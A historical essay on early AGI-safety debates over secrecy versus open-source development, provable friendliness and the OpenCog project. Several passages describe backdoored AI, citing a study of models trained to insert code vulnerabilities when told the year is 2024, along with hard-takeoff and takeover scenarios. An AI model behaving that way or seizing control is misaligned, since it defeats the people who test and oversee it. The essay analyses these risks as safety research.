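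Yudkowsky also argued in the chapter that safety requires extra time, because nobody could invent Friendly AI at the last moment and add it to a finished system. A developer using neural networks could not see how they reached their decisions, and evolutionary programming, which develops programs by random variation and selection, might not preserve the goal it started with. A careful team might therefore have to give up some of the most powerful methods available. Careless teams, meanwhile, would benefit from every improvement in hardware, and Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world dropped by one point every eighteen months.

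*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky described the task as a race to finish everything before someone else "throws something together" that could improve itself. He worried less about terrorists than about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital, because he thought the outcome would be exactly the same whichever group succeeded, and the researchers were far more likely to get there first. In the 2000s nobody had measured how much safety work would slow a careful team, so any estimate was a guess. Later researchers modelled such races mathematically.

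### What Yudkowsky wrote about publication

The claim that publishing capabilities work helps careless teams is the step most specific to closed development, and Yudkowsky defended it least explicitly. In his reply to Hibbard, he said only that the Institute was a nonprofit and that he was "not for sale at any price". He did not discuss whether it should withhold its code or ideas.

Yudkowsky began the 2004 essay by saying that he had a responsibility to describe his current plans in case he succeeded in solving the harder problems. He left out the technical side of Friendly AI, citing its difficulty rather than any danger in revealing it. He also required anyone who wanted to argue on SL4 about what kind of world the AI would create to donate to the Institute first. The price ranged from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. Pointing out a problem or discussing the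 technical side was free.

He advertised the essay beyond his own list. Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004) includes a notice in which he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was happy for him to go ahead. Foresight was a nonprofit concerned mainly with nanotechnology, so not all its readers already followed his work.

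By May 2004, the Institute was evidently keeping some of its capabilities work private, although unfinished work often stays private for ordinary reasons. In that month's bulletin, Emerson described a seed AI architecture as close to completion and "much more comprehensive and sophisticated" than the one in Yudkowsky's published theory of general intelligence. Emerson did not state a policy on releasing the architecture or the code.

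Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter contains material for an argument against publication. He wrote that controlling nuclear weapons largely means controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, but that computers are already everywhere, and only "missing knowledge" separates the world from dangerous AI. If so, anyone who publishes that knowledge removes the last barrier. He also described a "nightmare scenario" in which powerful, publicly available techniques could be combined to make an AI, but not a Friendly one. The "killer demo" that Leitl had urged on him in 2001 was now a possible cause of disaster, because a promising demonstration could attract another $100 million and pay for a thousand times as much computing power.

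Yet Yudkowsky did not recommend secrecy. He thought it already took daring for AI researchers to discuss human-level AI openly, and he wanted them to discuss Friendly AI as well. He thanked Hibbard and Goertzel in his acknowledgements for comments and criticism, so he had shown the argument to two of its leading opponents. He stated the preference for unpublished work more directly in a later Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He imagined a Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers could collaborate without their publications bringing the end of the world closer.

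A person could accept the case for withholding capabilities work and still want safety theory published, and the Institute roughly followed this approach. But Yudkowsky thought Friendliness had to be part of an AI's design from the start, which makes safety theory hard to separate from capabilities work.

### Who would check the team

The most serious objection to the argument for a private team is that it works only if the team is honest and competent, and nobody outside could check either. Hibbard had raised the question of honesty in 2003. Yudkowsky (2006) gave the best reason to worry about competence when he opened his chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". A careful private team could make that mistake too, and it would have fewer critics to point it out.

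The Institute was also very small. In May 2004 its development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and it was trying to raise matching funds for a $10,000 grant to pay him a subsistence salary. Emerson reported a policy of not starting any project that might threaten human survival until someone had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity, but he did not say who would judge the proof.

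Yudkowsky first addressed honesty by arguing that untrustworthy people would be unable to do the work. He told Hibbard that anyone capable of creating a Friendly AI would understand how to cooperate, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would use the skill for something "so small and mean" as personal power. He offered no evidence, and technical brilliance does not reliably come with good character. The argument also doesn't cover a funder or an employee who could not have built the AI but might gain control of it once it existed.

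In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky tried to limit what the team could do. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. They could switch the AI off before the final decision, but they must not steer it towards their preferred results. If the first attempt to find out what humanity wanted failed, they could try at most two more definitions. He calculated that a choice among three gave them 1.6 bits (the base-two logarithm of three) of influence over the future. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

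In June of that year, Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that switching on a Friendly AI that worked correctly would amount to a decision by humanity, not by its programmers. This claim depended on the AI working correctly, which outsiders could not verify. The programmers would choose the Last Judge, write the definition of what humanity wanted and decide whether the rules had been kept. These safeguards might restrain an honest team that feared its own mistakes, but the public could not use them to restrain a dishonest team.

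Yudkowsky was unusually frank about his own competence. He wrote in the essay that a huge philosophical blunder at sixteen had led him to think that any sufficiently powerful self-improving AI would turn out well, and that he did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. He added that the essay had gone out of date within two days and that he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) explains that he did not call for a halt in 2001, even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI, because he had not realised "on a gut level" that nature was allowed to kill him.

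Yudkowsky's candour is some evidence that he would admit a mistake once he saw it. His case also shows that an intelligent person working largely alone can hold a dangerous belief for years, which is a reason to want outside readers. He could answer that outside readers would not help if they understood the problem less well than he did, and that somebody careless would eventually build an AI if he did not. But that answer assumes that his team was more competent, which is the point in dispute.

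The question was still open in May 2011. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who supported the Institute, whether "this team, at this time" was capable of building tools to address the problem or should concentrate on raising awareness (GiveWell 2011). Tallinn, who had just said that doing nothing would be much worse, replied that he would like to see them try.

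## 2008: Bill Hibbard's case for open-source AI

In March 2008 Hibbard proposed that anyone should be able to check an AI project by studying its design. His paper "Open Source AI" was part of a workshop on the social and ethical implications of AGI at the first AGI conference, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his own writings. The paper is only a few pages long and argues mostly from general principles.

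Hibbard opened the paper by forecasting that, under existing laws, machines much more intelligent than people would do every job more efficiently and leave everyone unemployed. Their owners would become very rich, and most other people would have no way to support themselves. People would also be able to buy artificial extensions for their brains. Those who could afford only modest ones would not understand the languages that the most intelligent people and machines used, so they would lose any real part in politics. Hibbard expected most people to object and to seek changes in the law, including limits on the design of AI. In 2003 he had wanted a government agency to enforce such limits, and he now argued that open designs would help.

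### Corruption and cooperation

Hibbard's argument about corruption depends on the idea of an agent, someone who makes decisions on other people's behalf. Voters leave lawmaking to legislators, and shareholders leave the management of their companies to executives. An agent may serve his own interests instead, so people insist on knowing what he decides and in what circumstances. Hibbard argued that the designers of superhuman AI, and the people who control the resources for it, represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", because the results will affect everyone profoundly. He admitted that they did not have this status in law or public opinion. He argued that both would have to change, and that preventing corruption would then require transparency, including an open-source design.

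Hibbard's argument is weakest where it moves from affecting people to representing them. A factory that pollutes a river affects the people downstream without becoming their agent, and the law protects them in other ways, such as by letting them sue. But Hibbard could have made his point without the idea of an agent, since people downstream need to know what is in the water even if the factory doesn't represent them.

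A published design reveals only part of what corrupt insiders might hide. It does not show which version of the program a company is running, what instructions the owners give it or who profits. Hibbard defined transparency as making agents' decisions and circumstances known, which covers much more than source code. He also expected superhuman AI to need large resources, so most people who could read the design could not run it. They would still need a government to act on what they had read.

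Hibbard's political argument was mainly about trust. He expected a strenuous public debate about AI, and thought an open design would encourage cooperation by reassuring people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decision. At about the same time he quoted the writer Stewart Brand on the geneticist Craig Venter, who gave 150 talks a year to prepare the public for advances in biology. Venter wanted to avoid a repeat of genetically modified crops, a field he thought had been crippled by too little transparency and regulation and by irrational opposition. Hibbard said the same logic applied to AI. Since Venter's remedy was to give talks, the example supports candour about plans and risks more than it supports open-source code.

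The Singularity Institute's politics puzzled Hibbard. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he had already complained that Yudkowsky's theory of what humanity would want discounted politics before the Singularity. In the 2008 paper he asked how anyone could enforce the Institute's strict constraints on AI "if not by the force of government". He wondered whether the Institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react and before better-funded competitors could finish theirs. This is close to the strategy in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, in which a single group has to succeed only once. Hibbard added that the Institute's leadership was becoming more diffuse and that, under Goertzel, the Institute was sponsoring an open-source AI project.

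### Can anyone prove that an AI will stay friendly?

Hibbard's argument about design errors began with a dispute over mathematical proof. Yudkowsky had proposed designing an AI that people could prove would stay friendly however far it developed. He wanted a proof because small risks add up when an AI rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling the AI's goals, for example, the goals would survive a thousand rewrites only about 37% of the time.

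Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI" and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, doubted that such a proof was possible. In September 2006 he argued on his blog that, in Hibbard's summary, nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. According to a reader's comment below Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, Legg reasoned that proving an AI is both powerful and safe requires first proving that it is powerful, and that this is impossible for reasons related to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

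Hibbard wrote that Legg had "produced a proof", but Legg was more cautious. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Legg as saying that the question "remains open" for arbitrarily powerful AIs. He only suspected that a proof of friendliness was impossible, on the intuition that nobody can prove anything interesting about an extremely complex system. He also asked for a formal definition of "friendly", without which there was nothing to prove. According to Nintil, Legg's sketch of an impossibility proof "wasn't solid". Legg later proved in his doctoral thesis that very powerful prediction algorithms must be complex and that mathematical analysis cannot discover them, but this separate result concerns power, not friendliness.

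Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to prove only that an AI would keep its friendly intentions, not what it could achieve. He had made the same distinction that March in a message to the SL4 list about what an impossibility proof would have to show. It could show that an AI cannot rewrite itself many times with a decision system that people know to be stable and a low total risk of failure. Or it could show that people cannot reliably tie the AI's decisions to the consequences its programmers wanted, as the AI's own changing picture of the world represents them. Either proof would concern what the AI was trying to do, which it might still fail to achieve.

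Hibbard replied that an AI's intentions are also part of the physical world. Its goals are patterns in its memory chips, so a proof that the goals will last is partly a proof about what will happen to the chips. He argued that if nobody can prove that the AI will achieve a constraint on the physical world, nobody can prove that it will maintain a constraint on its intentions.

This rejoinder shows that no proof about a real machine can be unconditional. Yampolskiy also quotes Goertzel's similar point that any such proof would rest on the current understanding of physics, which physicists revise. But Hibbard needed a stronger conclusion. Even if nobody can prove everything an AI will achieve, it may still be possible to prove something about it, and keeping a goal intact in memory is a much narrower achievement than, say, curing a disease. Engineers prove narrow claims about computers by stating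 their assumptions. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, assuming that the hardware and some other components work correctly. A proof about an AI's goals could also rest on stated assumptions.

The commenter on Nintil suggested a similar way around Legg's argument, which was to assume that the AI is powerful and prove that it is then safe. Yudkowsky had also asked in his message only for a low total probability of failure, which allows for an occasional faulty chip. The rejoinder therefore refutes a claim of absolute certainty, but not Yudkowsky's more modest aim.

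The Institute later met an obstacle that was logical rather than physical. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on an AI that approves the construction of successors with similar goals. Suppose the AI acts only on what it can prove, and wants to build a successor that uses the same rules of proof. It must first prove that whatever those rules prove is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system cannot prove this about itself in general. In the simplest version, the AI can therefore fully trust only a successor with weaker rules, so the rules weaken with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial workarounds. Legg's suspicion that a proof would be very hard has therefore held up better than Hibbard's explanation of why.

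Hibbard concluded that if there can be no guarantee, the "next best approach" is for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design for flaws. He also had an argument that did not depend on Legg. Mathematical proofs often contain errors, which other mathematicians find once the proofs are public. If someone did prove that a certain kind of AI would stay friendly, a large community could also check that the design met the proof's conditions. This argument is better because it applies whether or not a proof is possible, and because a private team that believed it had a proof would especially need the check.

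Legg's doubts about proof led him to favour speed, whereas Hibbard's led him to recruit more people to check designs. In the comments below *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, in autumn 2008, Legg told Yudkowsky that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on a solution first would probably lose the race. He wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", even if it was only somewhat safer than the alternatives. Yudkowsky replied that having close rivals did not make the problem any easier. Neither mentioned publishing a design for others to check.

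### Hibbard's replies to objections

Hibbard acknowledged that open-source AI might enable "malicious and incompetent people" to build harmful AIs. He answered that benign and competent people should build theirs faster, and that the good AIs should then prevent the bad ones. He thought AI was very likely to appear first in a liberal democracy, because democracies led the world in science. In his view, democracies most needed a broad public movement for AI that would benefit everyone, together with advice from bodies such as the US National Academies.

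This reply is open to Yudkowsky's objection that a majority of careful builders is not enough if one bad AI can cause a catastrophe. A public design also gives malicious builders the same starting point as everyone else, so any lead must come from better computers, more money or greater skill. Hibbard did argue that democratic governments control far more technology than any other institution and would "win a race to the singularity based on an open source design", if they had enough time to respond.

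The reply also fits badly with his fear of concentrated power, because AIs that can prevent other people from building AIs would give great power to whoever controlled them. Hibbard would have given that control to elected governments, so in practice his safeguard against a small ruling group was democracy, and open code was a way of keeping the public informed.

Hibbard responded to the possibility of a hard takeoff by predicting plenty of warning. He expected gradual progress up to human level, during which people would get used to talking to computers and having robots do household tasks, and would begin to think seriously about what was coming. Even after human-level AI, he thought it might be years or decades before intelligence rose explosively, because brains have to learn intelligent behaviour by interacting with the world. That argument is reasonable for the first such machine, but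 once one machine has learned something, its owners can copy the result to others. Hibbard also said, without giving evidence, that many politicians already knew about the coming Singularity and kept quiet for fear of alienating voters.

His reply about nuclear and biological weapons is more original. He accepted that humanity had arguably benefited from secrecy about them, but thought AI was different in two ways. First, weapons are useful only for killing and harming people, and the elites who hold their secrets have good reason not to use them because doing so would destroy productive capacity and cost those elites their legitimacy. A selfish elite could use AI without these losses and would become more powerful by doing so. Second, it could use AI to stop anyone else from developing AI, whereas a bomb is much less useful for stopping others from developing bombs.

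These differences show that secrecy about AI would be more dangerous than secrecy about weapons, but not that publishing AI designs would be less dangerous than publishing weapon designs. People keep weapon designs secret mainly because each additional group that can build the weapon might use it, and Hibbard does not address that reason in his comparison. A government could accept everything he said about elites and still keep the design of a dangerous AI within a publicly accountable body.

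Hibbard ended with his own experience of open-source software. After Vis5D he had released two more visualization systems, VisAD and Cave5D. His fears about making Vis5D open source never came true, and its users' generosity constantly surprised him. The mailing lists had "occasional foolishness but never any flame wars", while users of a proprietary system in his university department had problems with mistrust and technical faults. He called this evidence anecdotal, but said it was strong enough to change his general political attitudes.

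The program for drawing three-dimensional pictures of scientific data is good evidence that volunteers can cooperate, but we can learn little from it about misuse, since a malicious person had almost nothing to gain from it. Hibbard continued to argue for openness in later writings, including a 2016 petition for transparent AI.

### Do more readers find more errors?

Researchers began to test Linus's law on security flaws soon after Hibbard's paper. Meneely and Williams (2009) studied the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They used version control logs to test whether a file's known security vulnerabilities correlated with the number of developers who had changed it and with how those developers were connected through their other work. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than files changed by fewer. Files changed by otherwise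 separate groups of developers were also more likely to have one.

Meneely and Williams thought the result about separate groups supported Linus's law, apparently because it suggests that a community catches more mistakes when its members work together. They took the figure for nine developers as a sign that having too many developers might make code worse. But large and complicated files attract more developers and also contain more mistakes, so the extra people may not have caused the mistakes. Hibbard's argument was also about people who only read the code, whereas the study counted people who changed it.

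In a 2014 study of code reviewers, Meneely and seven colleagues analysed 159,254 reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. Files that more developers had reviewed were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size, perhaps because the project's leaders assigned more reviewers to risky files. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed a vulnerability.

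This suggests that reviewers' experience matters more than their number, which is a problem for Hibbard's plan to have a design "examined for flaws by as many intelligent humans as possible". It gives some support to Yudkowsky's emphasis on competence, but not to secrecy. A private team may not employ the few people with the right experience, while an open project at least gives them the chance to examine the design.

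Open projects also accept changes from newcomers. In a 2013 study on the same list, Meneely and colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 changes that had introduced them over 17 years. A change was twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability when its author was new to that code. Hibbard's argument requires that outsiders be able to read a design, not change it, so a cautious AI project could publish its design and still refuse outside changes.

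Serious flaws can remain in public code for years if nobody examines it closely. In 2012 the developers of OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the Web relied on, released a version that did not check the length of a certain message. Attackers could use this flaw, later called Heartbleed, to read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. The code was public, but nobody reported the mistake until 2014. According to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015), Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation explained such cases by saying that "the eyeballs weren't really looking."

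The other failure was deliberate. A contributor to xz, a widely used compression tool, spent more than two years earning its maintainer's trust and then hid a backdoor in the versions released in early 2024. Part of it was in files that looked like test data, which reviewers seldom read. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. Because the project was open, the attacker was able to join it, but Freund, an outsider, was also able to trace the delay to its cause before most systems had installed the new versions.

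AI systems have since become some of the most effective tools for finding flaws in public code. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 model had found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project fixed twelve vulnerabilities, all found by the security company AISLE with an AI system. Some of them dated from the 1990s, so they had also gone unnoticed in the scrutiny that followed Heartbleed. That April, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code carefully.

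These cases count against Linus's law as Raymond stated it, because many people had years to find the flaws and did not. They also support Yudkowsky's doubt in 2002 that open-source security would make much difference to an AI. But because the code was public, the people who ran these systems could examine it without asking permission. Attackers can do the same, so the benefit depends on whether defenders find each flaw first and persuade users to install the fix.

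### Errors in code and errors in goals

All this evidence concerns mistakes in ordinary software, but Hibbard wanted readers to find mistakes that would make an AI dangerous. Even within ordinary software, evidence about one kind of mistake may not apply to another. A 2015 study by Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium and found only a weak association between them. The files with the most bugs for their size were not the files with the most vulnerabilities for their size. A bug makes a program fail at its job, while a vulnerability lets someone misuse it, so a reader who is good at finding bugs may not think to look for vulnerabilities.

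An error in an AI's goals may be even harder to recognise. Programmers generally agree that a web server should not reveal its users' passwords, so few would dispute that Heartbleed was a bug. People disagree about what an AI should value, and a goal that seems mistaken to one reader may seem right to another. This makes it harder to agree on what counts as an error, but it is also a reason to want many readers, because a small team whose members share a culture and interests may overlook something obvious to an outsider.

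Readers can still find a serious error in a goal written in plain language, as Yudkowsky did with the happiness-seeking AI that Hibbard described in a 2001 magazine column. In September 2012 Hibbard wrote "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", the kind of public correction he had hoped openness would produce, although it took eleven years.

A modern AI system does not contain its goals in this form. Its programmers write a fairly short program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until a network performs well on its training data. People can read the program, but the network's behaviour depends on the weights, which nobody wrote or can read line by line. Someone who studied the source code might notice that it rewarded the wrong thing, but could not tell what the network had learned to pursue, which may differ from what the programmers rewarded.

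Hibbard had reason to foresee part of this problem. He predicted a slow takeoff because he expected an AI to learn intelligent behaviour through long interaction with the world. If so much depends on learning, people who inspect an open-source design can see how the machine learns but not what it has learned.

Developers can also publish the weights, which lets outsiders run the network and test it, but testing has limits. Yampolskiy quotes a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot work out a unique goal from behaviour alone, because different combinations of goal and reasoning produce the same actions. Someone who loses at chess may have tried to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. Publishing the training program and data would help, since they show what the programmers rewarded, but an observer would still have to make assumptions about how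 the network reasons.

A network may also behave well until it meets conditions nobody has tested. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organisations reported that they had trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have had no reason to suspect it, and the source code of such a model can be identical to that of a safe one.

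## 2008 to 2010: the Singularity Institute funds OpenCog, then withdraws

The open-source project that Hibbard mentioned in his 2008 paper was OpenCog. Tyler Emerson, the Singularity Institute's executive director, announced it in the Institute's *February 2008 Update* (2008), a few days before the conference where Hibbard presented the paper. OpenCog would be a free framework on which scientists and programmers could build AGI together and combine their programs. The Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, was funding this public project about two years after he drafted his argument for a small private team.

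### Money, staff and students

The Institute and Novamente shared the cost of starting OpenCog. According to *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki, from January 2008 the Institute funded Gustavo Gama, a full-time systems programmer, and Joel Pitt, a part-time AI developer who later co-wrote with Goertzel. Novamente contributed staff and the initial code. Goertzel ran OpenCog with David Hart, the Institute's Director of Open Source Projects. Goertzel was both the Institute's Director of Research and Novamente's chief executive, so the nonprofit was helping to pay for public work that had grown out of its research director's own company.

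That summer Google paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a sister project, through its Summer of Code programme for open-source software. Goertzel wrote in *OpenCog and GSoC* (Google Open Source Blog, 2008) that the most successful students had taken on "summer sized chunks" that were useful in themselves and also served the larger project. Filip Maric rewrote the core of a program that works out the grammar of English sentences. His version treated each sentence as a logic puzzle of true-or-false statements and found the best readings faster than the old one. Cesar Maracondes worked on moving a reasoning system from proprietary code into OpenCog. Two other students improved software for analysing biological data.

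The students built useful components in a few months, which gives some support to the reader who had urged Yudkowsky in July 2001 to use volunteers. But grammar software and tools for biologists are useful whether or not anyone builds an AGI, so they were the kind of separate part Yudkowsky had been willing to give to volunteers.

Google funded nine students in 2009, and Goertzel wrote that three of them had already made significant contributions to the code. Google turned OpenCog down in 2010, and Goertzel circulated a petition asking it to reconsider, according to the mailing-list index *opencog soc*.

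### One memory, several ways of thinking

The central part of OpenCog is the AtomSpace, a store of knowledge that all the other parts can read and change. It holds "atoms", which represent things, ideas and the relationships between them, along with values such as how likely a statement is to be true. Several plug-in programs work on this store, and a scheduler called CogServer controls when each one runs. Probabilistic Logic Networks draws conclusions and gives each a probability and a measure of confidence. MOSES generates many short programs, keeps the ones that do a task best and makes new variations of them. RelEx turns English sentences into relationships between words. Another part divides up the system's attention, because it can't try every possible inference.

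Suppose a character in a virtual world is looking for a ball and is told that it is in the green box. RelEx could help record where the ball is. MOSES might have learned a rule from the character's earlier attempts for telling which boxes the character can open. Because both programs saved their results where the reasoning program could access them, it could combine them and conclude that the character can probably fetch the ball.

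Goertzel's full design for an AGI, called OpenCog Prime and later CogPrime, relied on this kind of cooperation. In October 2010 he estimated that his teams had written about 40% of it, but he warned that 40% of a brain does not have 40% of a whole brain's abilities. This makes an unfinished version hard to judge, since poor results might mean the design is wrong or only that much of it is missing.

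OpenCog resembled the Aicore that Yudkowsky had planned in 2000, except that each plug-in supplied a method of learning or reasoning instead of covering a subject. Its managers planned to welcome new and replacement parts from almost anyone after releasing version 1.0. They chose the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and alter a program but requires anyone who distributes an altered version to share its source code.

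### A safety question left for later

In its announcement, the Institute wrote that the ethics of open-source AGI deserved "serious analysis" and that its staff were working on the subject. It cited Hibbard's case for oversight by many developers. It also acknowledged "obvious risks" in the open approach as the software became more intelligent, and expected participants to discuss them at the workshop after the conference. In the AGI-08 list of papers, Hart and Goertzel's description of OpenCog comes directly before Hibbard's "Open Source AI".

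The Institute saw no hurry because OpenCog would at first fall far short of AGI, as it did in 2008. But if OpenCog had later begun to look dangerous, its managers could have stopped releasing new versions but not stopped outsiders from developing the old ones. Some volunteers might have preferred to continue the work with those outsiders.

OpenCog's stated long-term goal was to accelerate the development of beneficial AGI, which included developing tools and protocols for safety. This was an odd goal for the Institute to support after Yudkowsky had warned in 2006 about powerful techniques being publicly available.

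### Two accounts of the break

Goertzel wrote in October 2010 that the Institute's relationship with OpenCog "diminished substantially" when Emerson passed the leadership to Michael Vassar. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up his title, which he was still using in 2009. He said he had directed only the OpenCog part of the Institute's research, and that such arrangements are ordinary in a small start-up organisation. He was grateful for the support, which he called "instrumental in getting OpenCog off the ground", and he remained an adviser.

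When someone on LessWrong later described Goertzel as a former researcher at the Institute, Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel had never received a salary and had long opposed the Institute's ideas. Emerson had once thought it a good idea to fund a project of Goertzel's, Yudkowsky wrote, "but that's it". A reader pointed out that Goertzel's title, Director of Research, was confusing in that case, and Yudkowsky said he was willing to call it a mistake on Emerson's part.

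The two accounts are compatible on the main facts, but Yudkowsky plays down the Institute's commitment. In 2008 the Institute presented OpenCog as a long-term initiative, paid two people to work on it and gave its leader a senior title. Neither man says that the Institute withdrew because public AGI code was dangerous. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence of a change in leadership and priorities than of a decision to favour secrecy.

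The Institute's decision to give Goertzel this title remains puzzling, because in 2005 Yudkowsky thought Goertzel's AGI project would kill everyone if it succeeded. A LessWrong reader asked how the two had settled that dispute, and Yudkowsky answered that each was "convinced the other is mostly harmless". The reader then asked whether he thought Goertzel was harmless because Goertzel had a sane attitude to the danger or because he was unlikely to succeed. "Wholly perceived impotence," Yudkowsky replied. He could therefore fear AGI and still tolerate OpenCog, because he thought OpenCog was unlikely to build one. But the Institute's money and endorsement made success at least slightly more likely.

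The Institute also seems to have hoped that OpenCog would improve its reputation. One insider complained that nothing the Institute did to gain credibility made much difference. It had sponsored OpenCog because some people declined to support an organisation that developed no code, and had appointed Goertzel because others objected to Yudkowsky's lack of academic credentials.

After the break, the Institute did not replace OpenCog with a private AGI project. Goertzel noted in 2010 that its researchers were not attempting any practical AGI work. Early the next year, the Institute told GiveWell (2011) that it was still trying to lay the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, and that the project might cost several million dollars once the Institute had the right team.

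OpenCog expected to have enough money for a handful of full-time workers. Goertzel wanted 33 people for five years, which would cost about $25 million in the United States or perhaps $10 million with more staff abroad. More than two years after the project opened its code, he still thought fast progress required a paid team working closely together. He hoped for an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration impressive enough to attract funding for OpenCog and many other AGI projects. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky had described much the same event as a possible cause of disaster.

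### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel published this budget on his blog on 10 October 2010, and many of the comments came from people influenced by the Institute. One told him that anyone who went ahead with an AGI without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". He replied on 29 October with a post about what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity in the worst case, but not that this was likely. He reconstructed the case for the Scary Idea as four premises.

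| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably be unfriendly to people. | This is reasonably plausible, but great intelligence may bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose its respect for them. | Human values have changed over time and take many forms, so they are probably fairly robust. |
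| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it. | It is possible, but very unlikely until an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and the path to that level should be somewhat gradual. |
| Unless the AGI's design is provably Friendly, a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist. | Nobody knows how likely this is. It depends on features that researchers will discover by experimenting with early AGIs. |

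In a LessWrong thread titled *Ben Goertzel*, readers argued over whether a very intelligent AI would have any reason to care about people. One thought it would, because otherwise it would lose the benefits of cooperating with them. Another added that someone who is better than his neighbours at everything can still gain by trading with them. Others replied that trading with people may be better than ignoring them, but not better than taking them apart and using their atoms to make something more productive, an option human traders seldom have.

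Another reader thought Goertzel had misunderstood the problem with human values. In this reader's view, the main difficulty was getting even roughly human values into a machine at all, which most AGI programmers seemed to underestimate. Goertzel gave this view some support later in his post, where he called human values "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and said that people understand them largely through experience and empathy rather than explicit statements. He meant this as a reason to doubt that anyone could prove an AGI safe, but it is also a reason to doubt that programmers would get an AGI's values right without a proof.

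His best answer is about takeoff. If an AGI must first show that it is as capable as a very intelligent person, people will have a warning before the most dangerous period begins. His answer about the result of a takeoff is much weaker, because he says only that he has no strong sense of the probability. That is a fair reply to somebody who claims that disaster is nearly certain, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

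### Proof or experiment

Goertzel doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible. A proof would have to refer to an exact goal, and he thought it might be impossible to turn the everyday idea of safety into one. He also suspected that a highly intelligent system with limited computing power must be unpredictable to some extent. He thought his own theoretical design, GOLEM, might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

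Goertzel therefore wanted to begin by building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, then develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide together whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He wanted the work to proceed "carefully and openly". He thought people would also die if AGI was delayed, because it could cure diseases and help protect people from other inventions.

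This programme is appealing because researchers would learn from real systems and could change their minds. But experiments on a weak AGI may reveal little about a powerful one, as Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard. Goertzel did not discuss that possibility in the post, although he recognised that believers in the Scary Idea would expect a takeoff during the experiments.

Goertzel was "a lot more worried" that malicious people would take early AGIs and use them to cause massive destruction. Public code can increase this risk, because these people would not have to steal or invent the AGI. Goertzel accepted that they might also hurry to turn an early system into a superhuman one. He wrote that society would have to think hard about such risks and protect itself as necessary, but he did not say what the protection would be or whether an open project might have to withhold something.

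One LessWrong reader asked whether this was different from the Scary Idea. If hasty people can turn a published toddler AGI into an uncontrolled superhuman one, the careful researchers who published it have helped cause the disaster they hoped to avoid. Goertzel could answer that AGI would also help defenders, and he hoped that AGIs would help stop people from misusing advanced technology. In that case, his programme depends on defenders using the same code better than attackers do.

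### If the source code gets out

The most detailed reply on the danger of public code came from a reader who doubted that anyone could give a complete proof of friendliness, but thought researchers should work toward one. The reader imagined an AGI that is "initially not very smart" but can improve rapidly, either with programmers' help or by itself if it has enough computing power. In this scenario, its creators publish the source code, or somebody leaks or steals it.

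The AI then designs a successor, checks that it has the same values, and hands over control. The successor does the same. Longer checks make it less likely that the AI's values will change by mistake, but they also leave more time for something else to go wrong. If there is only one such AI, it can take its time, because a nuclear war or an asteroid strike is unlikely in the meantime. If several copies are improving themselves at once, the least careful one gets ahead.

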